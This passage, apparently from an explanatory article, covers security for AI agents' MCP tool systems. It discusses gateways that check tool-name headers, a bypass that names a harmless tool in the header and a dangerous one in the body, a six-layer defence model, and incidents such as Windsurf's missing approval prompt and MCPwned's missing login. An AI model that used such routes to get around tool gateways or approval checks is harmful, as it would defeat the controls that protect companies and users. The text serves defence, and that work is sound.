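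A gateway receives calls before they reach the servers, so a company can apply the same login and tool rules to every call. Since July, clients have had to put the tool's name in a header of each HTTP request, so a gateway can block a dangerous tool without reading the body. Servers must reject a request if the header and body name different tools. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the gateway by naming a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body.

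The header doesn't normally contain the arguments. To stop an attack like CVE-2026-26118, the gateway would have to read them and recognise a malformed resource identifier, which requires rules for each tool.

Dhamsania recommends a gateway for companies with more than a handful of servers, because separate checks depend on every developer getting them right. A gateway can also raise an alarm when a tool's definition changes. But it is itself an attractive target, as LiteLLM's flaws showed. It also protects only the traffic that passes through it, so it would not have stopped the API Connections attack.

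### Layers with few defences

Rostamzadeh and colleagues divide an MCP system into six layers: the model, the host application, the client software, the server and its tools, the network transport, and the registries and supply chain that distribute servers. For each attack, they name the layer that could block it first and a secondary layer that can contain the damage if the first one fails.

The host application, the transport and the supply chain are the layers with few defences. The host is particularly important because it has access to both the model's intended call and the tool's description before the call runs. Windsurf's failure to ask for approval was in the host layer. The missing login in MCPwned fits the transport layer, and the directories that accepted OX Security's test entry are part of the supply chain.

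A company can close part of the supply-chain gap itself by keeping a list of approved servers. AWS recommends keeping such a list and checking where a server came from before giving it credentials. The list should also record each server's network address and tool definitions, because either can change after approval.

The six layers leave out the cloud's own permission system, which is understandable in a study of MCP. But a company that used them as a checklist could overlook the cloud roles its connectors use. Those roles would still limit an attacker who got past every MCP defence.
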